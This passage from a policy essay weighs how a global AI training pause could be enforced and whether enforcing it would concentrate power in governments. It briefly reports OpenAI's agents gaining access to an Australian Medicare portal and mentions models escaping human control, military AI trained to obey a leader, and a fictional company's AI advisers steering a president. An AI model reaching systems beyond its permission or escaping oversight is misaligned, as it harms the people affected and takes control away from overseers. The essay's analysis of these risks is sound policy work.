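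The Commission also has few people for this work. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect, and the office has since begun adding 38 people. A panel of 60 outside experts advises the office, and the Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models escaping human control. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers tell it. These would help it judge models on sale in Europe, but it would still depend on the companies for information about models that aren't on sale there.

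### Brazil, Canada and Australia

In 2024 Brazil blocked X, Elon Musk's social network. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, had ordered X to remove accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused and closed its Brazilian office, which left it without the legal representative that Brazilian law required. On 30 August Moraes ordered internet providers to block the site. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, and took money from both companies to pay X's fines.

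X gave in after 39 days. It removed the accounts, named a representative and paid fines of about $5 million. But Moraes had asked only for changes that X could easily make inside Brazil, and Brazilians could use other social networks in the meantime. An order to stop a training run in Texas would require much more of a company, and blocking the best AI models would hurt many Brazilian businesses.

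The American government responded in July 2025, when Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing court orders against American social media companies and the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro. His administration also put sanctions on Moraes. The court still convicted Bolsonaro that September.

Canada had passed a 3% tax on the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. The first payments, covering revenue back to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025, and American companies expected to owe about $2 billion. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June, and two days later Canada announced that it would drop it. The talks resumed, but Trump raised tariffs on many Canadian goods to 35% in August and broke off the talks again in October over a television advertisement.

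Trade probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. Canada sent about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, and Brazil only about an eighth. The EU is closer to Brazil, at around a fifth, but its 27 governments would have to stay united under pressure. Two cases are not enough to predict what the EU would do.

In Australia, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Australia opened an inquiry into the company in 2026, and no penalty appears to have followed by early December. Australian officials can study the portal's records to see what the agents did there, but they would need OpenAI's logs and staff, which are mostly in the United States, to learn why. Australia's government had decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing a general AI law, so its officials probably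 have weaker powers to demand access to a model than the Commission does.

### American threats over digital rules

In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs on any country whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies, and to restrict that country's access to American chips. That December his trade office named European companies, including the AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU did not change its policies.

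The Supreme Court made some of these threats harder to carry out in February 2026, when it ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs on Brazil and Canada did not authorise them. Presidents can still impose tariffs under other laws, though the one best suited to punishing digital rules requires an investigation first. The Commission kept enforcing its rules and fined Google €890 million in July under a separate law on digital markets. By December the United States had not acted on its threat over the AI Act. Bloomberg warns that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could raise tensions again, because Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

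Chips may be a better means of pressure than tariffs. The Commerce Department's November rule on chips in overseas data centres covers certain shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian cloud firm may therefore need Washington's permission to buy chips that an American competitor in the same city can import freely. The rule is aimed at China, but it also makes it harder for these countries to rely less on American cloud firms.

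### Countries that control steps in making chips

Four countries without a leading AI company each control a step in advanced chipmaking that the leading companies would need years to replace.

| Country | What its companies supply | If they refused to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | All extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | Chip factories could not expand, and their existing machines would eventually lack parts and servicing |
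| Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced chips | Most production of new AI chips would stop |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips | Production would fall once stocks ran out |
| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals for printing chips, and the machines that apply them | Factories would slow down once stocks ran out |

Any of these countries could slow the growth of computing power, but none could switch off the chips that companies already own. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours and one of 5 × 10²⁶ in about two months, so a company could break a halt many times without buying more chips. Refusing to supply chips also would not force a company to admit inspectors, lower its prices or share its models.

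Past disputes suggest that this leverage is hard to use. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The Korean companies kept producing and found other suppliers for some of what they needed, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory within days, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Extreme-ultraviolet machines are much harder to replace than chemicals or simple chips, but a country that withheld them should still expect retaliation.

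The four countries also depend on the United States for their defence. Since 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government has refused to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Using the same power against an American company would be a very different decision. American export law also applies to these machines, because ASML makes their light source in San Diego.

So these countries probably could not enforce a halt against the American government's wishes. But if the United States wanted a halt, it would need their help to keep chips and machines away from everyone else, and they could ask for something in return.

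### How a treaty would weaken the companies' best argument

AI companies can argue to their home governments that any restraint will help rival countries. This argument has some force against a halt on training. If the United States stopped alone for two years and a Chinese company caught up in the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate, that company could lead for the remaining eighteen months, an outcome few members of Congress would want to defend.

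The argument is much weaker against limits on a company's market power. If officials stop Anthropic from buying a competitor, no Chinese developer gets a better model. A tax on Anthropic's profits might leave less money for research, but during a pause the company could not spend that money on more capable models.

A treaty that also bound China would remove most of the companies' argument, because American companies would not fall behind Chinese ones by obeying a limit that applied to both. This would work only if American lawmakers believed that China was complying. If inspectors could not show this, companies would say that China was cheating, and some of their evidence might be good, because they study rival models closely. They could also ask for subsidies or approval of mergers, arguing that the United States must be ready to race when the pause ends.

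A formal treaty would need approval from two thirds of the US Senate, the same share needed to override a veto, so it too would depend on Republican votes. A president could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could leave it just as easily.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI dangers, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to use the next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to try to prevent misunderstandings. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*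 (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

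The two governments have announced no limits on what a company may train. Their rivalry over chips continued during the talks. The United States introduced new controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The talks may still help a later treaty, because officials who have exchanged testing methods would find it easier to agree on what to inspect. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

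### Whether arms control would work for AI

Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, suggests why the talks produced these agreements and not a halt. He thinks governments can borrow the framework of nuclear arms control, including red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels, but not its enforcement. A pause requires each country to give up an advantage now and trust its rivals to do the same. Washington would not accept a freeze it could not verify in China, and Beijing would not want to stop while American companies were ahead.

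Amir therefore prefers restraints that benefit a country even if its rivals ignore them. He proposes requiring human authorisation for any use of lethal force, because an army whose machines escalate a conflict without permission endangers itself first. He also wants direct communication lines between the major powers, so that a false alarm from an automated system does not start a war. The United States and China have now agreed to versions of both, which is good evidence that he is right about what rivals will accept.

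It is weaker evidence that they will keep to these restraints. If automated weapons react faster than people can, an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Each side would then have to trust the other to comply, as it would under a pause.

Amir objects that inspectors cannot examine a model the way they can examine a nuclear reactor. This objection has less force against the plan of Scher and colleagues, because their inspectors would examine chips, and a large data centre is at least as easy to find as a uranium plant. But the objection still seems right about the draft treaty's restrictions on research, because inspectors would find it much harder to verify what researchers are thinking about than to count chips.

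His argument also concerns rival governments more than companies. If both governments wanted to stop their own companies, each could use its own courts and police, and inspectors would only have to satisfy the other government. The main difficulty is getting both to want this at the same time.

### What smaller states would get to decide

Amir sees a modest role for countries like Australia. They cannot enforce a pause, but they can bring the United States and China together and draft standards that neither would accept from the other. This could influence the terms of a halt, though the two rivals would still decide whether to adopt them.

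The draft treaty gives smaller states even less influence. Scher and colleagues expect that states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development" might join the United States and China on the executive council, but they want to keep the council small so it can change the rules quickly. The two leading states would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose economic sanctions on those that refused to join the treaty.

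A country that joined would accept limits on its own chips and research, and would receive access to AI, probably mostly from the companies that led before the halt. The draft would give smaller states a limited say over the halt but no new say over those companies. It does not let participating countries challenge the companies' prices, inspect how the companies use their models internally or stop them from withdrawing a service.

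*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier paper from the same institute, has a similar gap. It proposes that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. They would later use it to halt both the development and deployment of frontier systems worldwide. A halt on deployment would restrict what companies sell, so it would reduce their power more than a halt on training alone. But whichever governments controlled the switch would still decide whether to use it.

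Barnett and Scher rate the risks of this plan and three alternatives. They rate a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for harmful lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship. Today's light regulation gets the same rating for lock-in. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but even supporters of a halt do not expect it to make power much less concentrated.

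Smaller states would have to negotiate for more, and their best chance would be before signing. A treaty would need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to control exports of chips, memory and manufacturing equipment, so before joining they could demand seats on the council, guaranteed access to existing models at regulated prices, or a rule against cutting off a member's public services. Once they had joined, they could withhold the export controls only by breaking the treaty. Taiwan would have the most to offer, but its seat would be the least certain because China does not recognise it as a state.

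Host states with large markets could make similar demands together. The EU could refuse to join unless the treaty gave its inspectors access to the internal models of companies that sell in Europe. The United States might reject this condition because it would expose some of the country's most valuable secrets to foreign officials. But the draft would already require the United States to admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres, so it could hardly object to European inspectors on principle.

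## The risk that enforcing a pause concentrates power in governments

A government enforcing a halt needs the power to stop any large training run, enter any large data centre and decide which projects may continue. No AI company has ever had such powers over its competitors. Even a market leader can lose customers, staff or a lawsuit, whereas an enforcement agency would have no competitors and would know every company's secrets. If the government also exempted its own projects, it could keep improving AI while forbidding everyone else to do so.

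*AI pause will likely backfire* concludes that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. Even 80,000 Hours, which wants governments to act against concentrated power, accepts that closer oversight of AI companies could help officials seize power.

Governments already have armies, prisons and tax offices, so the risk depends on how much power enforcing a pause would add. Officials could use the new powers to punish companies they disliked, exempt a secret military project, or redirect the inspectors' surveillance to other purposes. They could also come to share the interests of the few companies they license.

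### Punishing a company for other reasons

Abuse would probably begin with a vague law. Suppose Congress lets officials stop any model that endangers national security, without defining the danger. A company annoys the president, perhaps with its chatbot's answers about an election. Officials declare its newest model dangerous and keep their evidence secret. The company could sue, but it would lose customers during the months it waited for a ruling, so it gives in. Other companies notice and change their behaviour without being ordered to.

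Parts of this have already happened. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic came under export controls in June, within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he would use such tools again on companies that do not cooperate with the government. Refusing to cooperate is a much looser test than training a model with more than a stated number of operations.

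*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority, but its leaders have plenty in their other jobs. One of them is Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission is investigating the leading AI companies. The Justice Department's own task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they bring charges or settle a case involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Such notice should stop different offices from contradicting one another, but it would also give a few political appointees the chance to slow a case against a friendly company.

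In an October commentary responding to Michael, the Cato Institute argues that the executive can pull a model without a specific statute, a threshold or published reasons, and could punish a company whose product it considers "too woke". Its claim that a company therefore cannot turn to the courts goes too far, because Anthropic sued over its exclusion from military supply and won under one of two statutes. But the claim is nearly right for export orders, which Congress exempted from most ordinary review.

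Courts can do even less about informal pressure, such as the White House's request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6, reported in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Such pressure can be illegal, and in 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York official who had allegedly pushed insurers to drop it as a customer. But during a halt, a company hoping for permission to train again would hesitate to sue the officials who could grant it.

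A numerical limit in a statute would leave officials less room to choose whom to punish. American merger law, for example, requires companies to report most mergers above a certain value, which a formula adjusts every year. But a limit can become outdated. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes a hypothetical safety researcher who finds something alarming in a model that has passed the legally required tests. Congress wrote the tests before that kind of model existed, and her manager tells her that her job is to pass them. A compute limit also loosens as training methods improve. At the threefold yearly rate, it would loosen about 16-fold in two and a half years. A formula like the one in merger law could correct for that trend, but not for a new kind of danger.

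Published reasons also help, because judges can test them. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason it gave appeared to be a pretext. Secret evidence is harder to test, but courts can require officials to disclose part of it. In 2012 President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a naval base in Oregon. Almost two years later, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the company should have had the chance to see and answer the unclassified evidence. A similar rule would have forced officials to tell Anthropic more in June.

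Michael promised on 4 November to publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI companies. He warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a law that could "kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Those legislators could also limit his own powers.

### A military project outside the halt

Defence ministries would ask for an exemption because rival armies might keep developing AI. If they got one, the government could move chips, model weights and some of the best engineers into a classified project. If only that project kept working during a two-year pause, it could be two years ahead of everyone else by the end, and most legislators would not know how capable its models were.

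80,000 Hours describes how a head of state could stage a coup if such a project's engineers trained military AI to obey that leader instead of the law. Once machines did most economic and military work, strikes and uprisings would have little effect. A dictator's death might not end the regime either, because AI systems could keep governing by the dictator's values.

All this is conjecture, but a project exempt from the pause could end rulers' dependence on people who can refuse orders. An early halt is supposed to preserve that dependence.

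Hiding the project might also be worthwhile, unlike hiding nuclear weapons. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reproduces an August 2026 discussion in which antra, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs, points out that AI is useful even in secret. A state has to reveal its bombs to deter anyone, but a hidden model can still write software, plan and hack. Antra doubts that regulators could prevent cheating for more than three or four years. That estimate comes from a casual online chat, but the comparison with bombs seems right.

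Past treaties show the difference inspectors make. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, which it could do secretly because the treaty had no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors to military sites, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. But they could not confirm that members had declared everything, and Syria's declaration was incomplete.

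A law that limited training would therefore have to cover the state's own data centres. 80,000 Hours suggests giving several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, access to secret capabilities, so that no single office has sole access. Inspectors from several countries would add some protection, because a foreign inspector has less reason to keep quiet about a secret project. Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since the early 1990s. But in Iraq in the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the government, which helped to discredit the inspections.

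### Surveillance that outgrows its purpose

Inspectors might start with a few hundred large data centres, but they would have more to inspect as AI became cheaper to train. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Matthew Barnett, 2023; not the Barnett who wrote with Scher) cites estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years. In image recognition, the computing needed to reach a given result has halved about every nine months. At these combined rates, the cost of training falls about 3.3-fold a year, so a run that cost $100 million at the start of a halt would cost $100,000 a little under six years later.

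The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep up to sixteen H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, that limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years to prevent the same abilities. The draft tries to avoid this by restricting research, but enforcing that would require monitoring researchers. Barnett thinks that stopping progress in methods would require policing what people ordinarily consider free speech. He concludes, with some uncertainty, that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

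The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion in *AI pause regs look risky* (2026). He says the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions with AI has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years, so a regulator would have to supervise more countries, firms and kinds of chips every year to keep the same abilities under control. He fears that the regulator would end up covering most software and hardware, because nothing clearly separates AI from other software and agencies tend to expand. He expects that even rules covering only the most powerful systems at any one time would in effect need a world government.

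These arguments are strong against a halt that lasts decades, but much weaker against one that lasts two years and stops only very large training runs. Such runs still need thousands of chips, which inspectors can find without entering anyone's home. Governments have also kept nuclear weapons to a few countries without a world government, although chips are easier to hide than a uranium plant. Hanson's tenfold figure is about the cost of using AI, which may fall faster than the cost of training it.

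Even modest inspections would produce records that officials might want for other reasons. An inspector who checks what a data centre is computing could see what its customers asked a model. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) points out that American agencies can already buy bulk personal data legally and use it to identify the owners of anonymous accounts. In a fictional scenario, he describes the FBI combining that data with AI-run fake personas to infiltrate protest groups.

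After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations. A secret court later accepted that this power covered records of most Americans' phone calls, which the public learned only from a leak in 2013. The power had an expiry date, which forced Congress to vote on it again in 2015. Congress had renewed it several times before, but after the leak it voted to end the bulk collection.

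Collecting less information would be safer. Inspectors who limit the connections between chips can prevent large training runs without reading customers' data. A law could also forbid officials to use inspection records for anything except enforcing the pause, much as American law restricts the use of census answers. The census protection has usually held, but Congress suspended it in 1942, and census officials helped the army find Japanese Americans to intern.

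### How a temporary halt could become permanent

Powers created for a short emergency are more worrying because the emergency might not be short. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of a very long pause, which he defined as restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He says this could happen if governments openly banned advanced AI, kept extending a temporary pause, or set safety rules so strict that no company could meet them. He compares the last of these to American nuclear power, which is legal but has hardly grown since 1990.

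Hanson expects a pause to be extended by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. He also thinks fear of a sudden jump in capability could make governments reluctant to end a long pause. He adds that engineers mostly learn to control things by working with them, which a ban on building powerful AI would prevent.

The historical record on whether temporary pauses become permanent is mixed. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research within about two years, and the American government ended its 2014 pause on funding some dangerous virus research after three years. Barnett contrasts these with the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, which a treaty made permanent in 1963, and with Germany's three-month nuclear shutdown in 2011, which became a full phase-out. Both of his permanent cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The Soviet Union broke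 the test moratorium in 1961, so the treaty replaced a pause that had failed. Germany had already decided in 2002 to close its reactors and had postponed the closures only months before the Fukushima accident.

AI companies would also lobby much harder to end a pause than molecular biologists could. A pause that ends too early because investors are losing money seems at least as likely as one that never ends.

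An expiry date on a government's powers works best when the legislature has to vote to extend them. Britain's Parliament reviewed the government's emergency coronavirus powers every six months and let most of them lapse after two years. An expiry date does little to limit the executive if it can renew its own powers. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than four decades.

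But requiring a renewal vote also lets a few legislators end a useful law. In July 2023 the American government lost its power to inspect high-risk chemical plants for security. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote. If a halt on AI training lapsed that way, companies could start large runs immediately. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the training limit to last longer than officials' emergency powers, which would expire soon, and by scheduling the vote to renew the limit a year before it expires.

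### When officials and licensed companies want the same thing

A long pause would give officials and the leading companies reasons to protect each other. The government would need the companies' models and engineers, and the companies would need permission to keep operating. Both could find newcomers inconvenient, since new firms would mean more inspections for officials and more competition for the companies. After some years, officials might treat a threat to the companies as a threat to the country.

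80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex, that gets its way without anyone having to break the law. In the story, the American government merges the country's AI projects under a secret council. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's models predict economic collapse, and he gives up.

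Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says the Biden administration wanted something similar. In remarks quoted by the conservative site PJ Media, he says officials told him that AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and that investors should not fund AI start-ups. He also says they planned to wrap the companies in a "government cocoon", protecting them from competition while dictating what they did, though he notes that he is paraphrasing this part.

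OpenAI's Sam Altman called Andreessen's account a "conspiracy theory", according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. Both men had a stake in the matter, since Andreessen invests in start-ups and OpenAI would probably have been one of the protected companies. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes a milder version from Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz, who says the White House thought it knew that only a few companies would be able to build big models. Officials could have believed that forecast without planning to make it come true.

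Andreessen's own firm has since become a key adviser to White House officials, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026) in *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*. Scott Kupor, another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, used to be one of the firm's managing partners (The News International, *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*). So officials and investors can grow close under light regulation too.

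Kupor supports some government oversight of AI companies. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that the government will not "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He wants outside auditors to report to company boards and officials to remain able to check the results.

One remedy is to separate the officials who promote an industry from those who police it. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because it did both for nuclear power, and gave safety regulation to a new agency. The Justice Department's AI task force currently combines the two roles, coordinating prosecutions and advising on laws that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Congress could split these jobs and bar officials from joining a licensed company for several years after they leave. The split would not help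 much if both agencies still depended on the same companies for expertise.

### How much the safeguards would slow enforcement

Some safeguards would not delay an order to stop training. The table shows how much training a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could complete before an order took effect, at the speed the draft treaty assumes.

| Safeguard | Delay | Operations completed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
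| Limit in statute, expiry date, vote on renewal | None | None |
| Published reasons and court review after the order | None | None |
| Approval by a judge within two days, before the order | 2 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Foreign inspection before the order | 5 days | 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Full court case before the order | 6 months | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

The five days come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a government roughly that long to admit inspectors to a suspected site. The six months are about how long the faster of Anthropic's two court cases took. In that time the data centre could complete three training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so requiring a full court case before every order would defeat the halt. A two-day delay would matter much less. The company could exceed a cap of 10²⁵ operations, but it would have finished only about 3% of a 5 × 10²⁶ run, and officials could make it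 delete the result.

Officials could instead stop training at once and go to court afterwards. In an emergency, American law already lets the attorney general start surveillance of a suspected foreign agent before going to a judge, as long as he applies to one within seven days. The judge hears only the government's account, which has sometimes been inaccurate or incomplete. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to watch a former Trump campaign adviser. Unlike a surveillance target, an AI company would know about the order and could answer the government's claims in court.

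A mistaken order to withdraw a product would cost a company far more than a week's delay in training, and would also harm its customers. Congress could therefore let officials halt training immediately but require them to persuade a judge before ordering a company to withdraw a model already on sale, unless the model is causing serious harm.

Limits on the state's own projects would not slow enforcement against companies either. They would help it, since no company could avoid the halt by moving its training run to the army. But they would slow the government's own AI work, so a president would probably resist them more than any other safeguard. If legislators could get only one safeguard, they should probably choose this one. A court can reverse a wrongful order against a company months later, but it may be unable to do anything about a government that has secretly gained a two-year lead.

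## Ways to spread power while a pause lasts

A halt on training gives a government time to spread power, but doing so requires separate measures. Congress could pass a levy within months, but splitting cloud businesses from model developers would take years. Some measures would also make the halt harder to enforce.

### Taxing revenue or profits

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Anthropic did make an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, but companies can deduct earlier losses from later profits. Five richer companies that sell or distribute AI (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

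Most proposals therefore tax something other than ordinary profit. A House bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the money would pay for housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. Senator Mark Kelly has suggested a tax on the industry's profits or revenues, according to the Tax Foundation. Even Amodei accepted, in the essay accompanying Anthropic's June framework, that taxes on AI companies might one day have to fund income support for displaced workers.

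Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee from January, has drafted a tax on data centres' gross receipts. According to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), the whole draft may not pass but pieces of it could, partly because two Republican senators have their own bills against data centres' tax incentives. The Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority under its budget procedure, though Trump could veto such a bill.

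A company owes a tax on receipts even when it makes no profit. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that the low rate in Wyden's bill could push a data centre's total taxes above 100% of its profits in some parts of the country. A 5% levy on Anthropic's second-quarter revenue would have taken $578 million, or 59% of its operating profit.

Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* objects that a tax that raises substantial revenue will probably do little to slow AI down. This hardly matters during a pause, which would already slow AI down. But a pause would wipe out most of the revenue from a tax on training compute, since companies could no longer do most of the training it taxed. A token tax would keep its base, though customers would bear part of the cost.

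In theory, a windfall tax, which takes profits above a normal return, suits a pause best. A pause law would stop rivals from overtaking the leading companies, so part of the leaders' profits would come from the law itself. Taxing that part should not discourage investment that the law still allows. In practice, officials would have to define a normal return, and companies can move profits abroad much more easily than workers can move their wages. The Tax Policy Center thinks substantial revenue may be years away.

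Taxes take some of the money companies make from market power but leave them with that power. Ramzanali argues that governments have long used taxes to check concentrated power, but a 5% levy is too small for that, and the companies could still easily afford to lobby. The revenue could pay for better enforcement, though, since the Federal Trade Commission and the export-control bureau together cost well under $1 billion a year.

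### Public shareholdings

*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) reports that Sam Altman has suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to an American public fund. Bernie Sanders wants them to give half, through a tax. Companies with at least $200 million in AI revenue would pay this tax in shares instead of cash, according to Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026). LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* puts the value of a half stake in the largest AI companies at about $7 trillion.

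The LPE Project argues that such a tax would be legal because the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells in 1929. Maryland took only a tenth of the shells, so the ruling is a weak precedent for taking half a company. Shareholders would argue that the government was seizing their property and owed them compensation, and the lawsuit could last for years.

The government could also buy shares in AI companies. In 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel and got no seat on the board. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump answered "I might" when TIME asked about similar deals with AI companies. But buying shares at the market price spreads ownership without taking any wealth from the existing owners, because the government pays what the shares are worth.

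A small stake would also give the public little control. Anthropic's founders hold just over half the votes, so if the other shares have equal votes, a tenth of those shares would carry about 5% of the total vote. A "golden share", which carries a veto over named decisions, would give the public more control. The American government received one in US Steel in 2025, and the president can use it to block plant closures. In an AI company, such a veto could cover mergers or decisions to cut off public services. It would reduce the company's power over markets and infrastructure, but would give much of that power to the president.

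Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes for their "civic dividends". Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may be seeking such stakes as insurance against regulation. This concern is especially relevant to a pause, because a government that owned part of an AI company would make money by ending the pause. An independent trust could hold the shares, but ministers would still know their value and could be swayed by it.

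Anthropic has offered a voluntary version, a public benefit fund holding 5% of its shares, which shares some of the company's wealth but does not share its power. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. A pause that lowered the share price would probably prevent these additions. The fund is also part of the company, and Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the AI companies have not settled who would choose the beneficiaries of their plans.

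### What a levy and a stake would be worth

The table compares a 5% levy on the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI with a 10% public stake in Anthropic. It uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace of $67 billion a year and both reported figures for OpenAI, $50 billion and $70 billion. The stake's value depends on whether one counts the shares that Anthropic may still have to issue. The falls in revenue and share price are illustrations, although Ant Group's valuation did end up about three quarters below what investors had expected.

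| Situation | 5% levy on both companies, per year | 10% of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No halt, first-day share price | $5.9–6.9 billion | $130–180 billion |
| Halt: revenue grows by half, shares fall by half | $8.8–10.3 billion | $65–90 billion |
| Halt: revenue stays level, shares fall by half | $5.9–6.9 billion | $65–90 billion |
| Halt: revenue falls by a fifth, shares fall by three quarters | $4.7–5.5 billion | $33–45 billion |

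Before a halt, the stake is worth as much as the levy would raise in 19 to 31 years. In the last row, it is worth six to ten years of the levy. But the stake produces no cash until the company pays dividends or the government sells shares. If the government sold a tenth of its holding each year, it would receive $13–18 billion in the first year at today's price. At half that price, it would receive $6.5–9 billion, not much more than the levy would raise.

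The levy is the steadier source of money during a halt because it depends on what customers pay now, not on what investors hope for. The amount it raises can still change quickly. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year before. The levy would have raised about $1.7 billion from the company in that period, up from $125 million a year earlier.

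A larger fund would be just as sensitive to share prices. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value Altman's 5% of six companies at about $800 billion. They calculate that if the government sold a tenth of those shares every year and prices rose by 10% a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years. It would collect $800 billion if a halt kept prices level, and $400 billion if prices halved at the start and stayed there. Hill and Menke consider even $1.4 trillion far too small for America's needs and prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which funds its spending from its returns.

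### Separating clouds from models

Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computing to AI developers while building models of their own, so they can favour their own models when capacity is short. Anthropic depends on all three, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the company's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued for separating the two businesses. Separation would reduce power over infrastructure and, indirectly, over markets.

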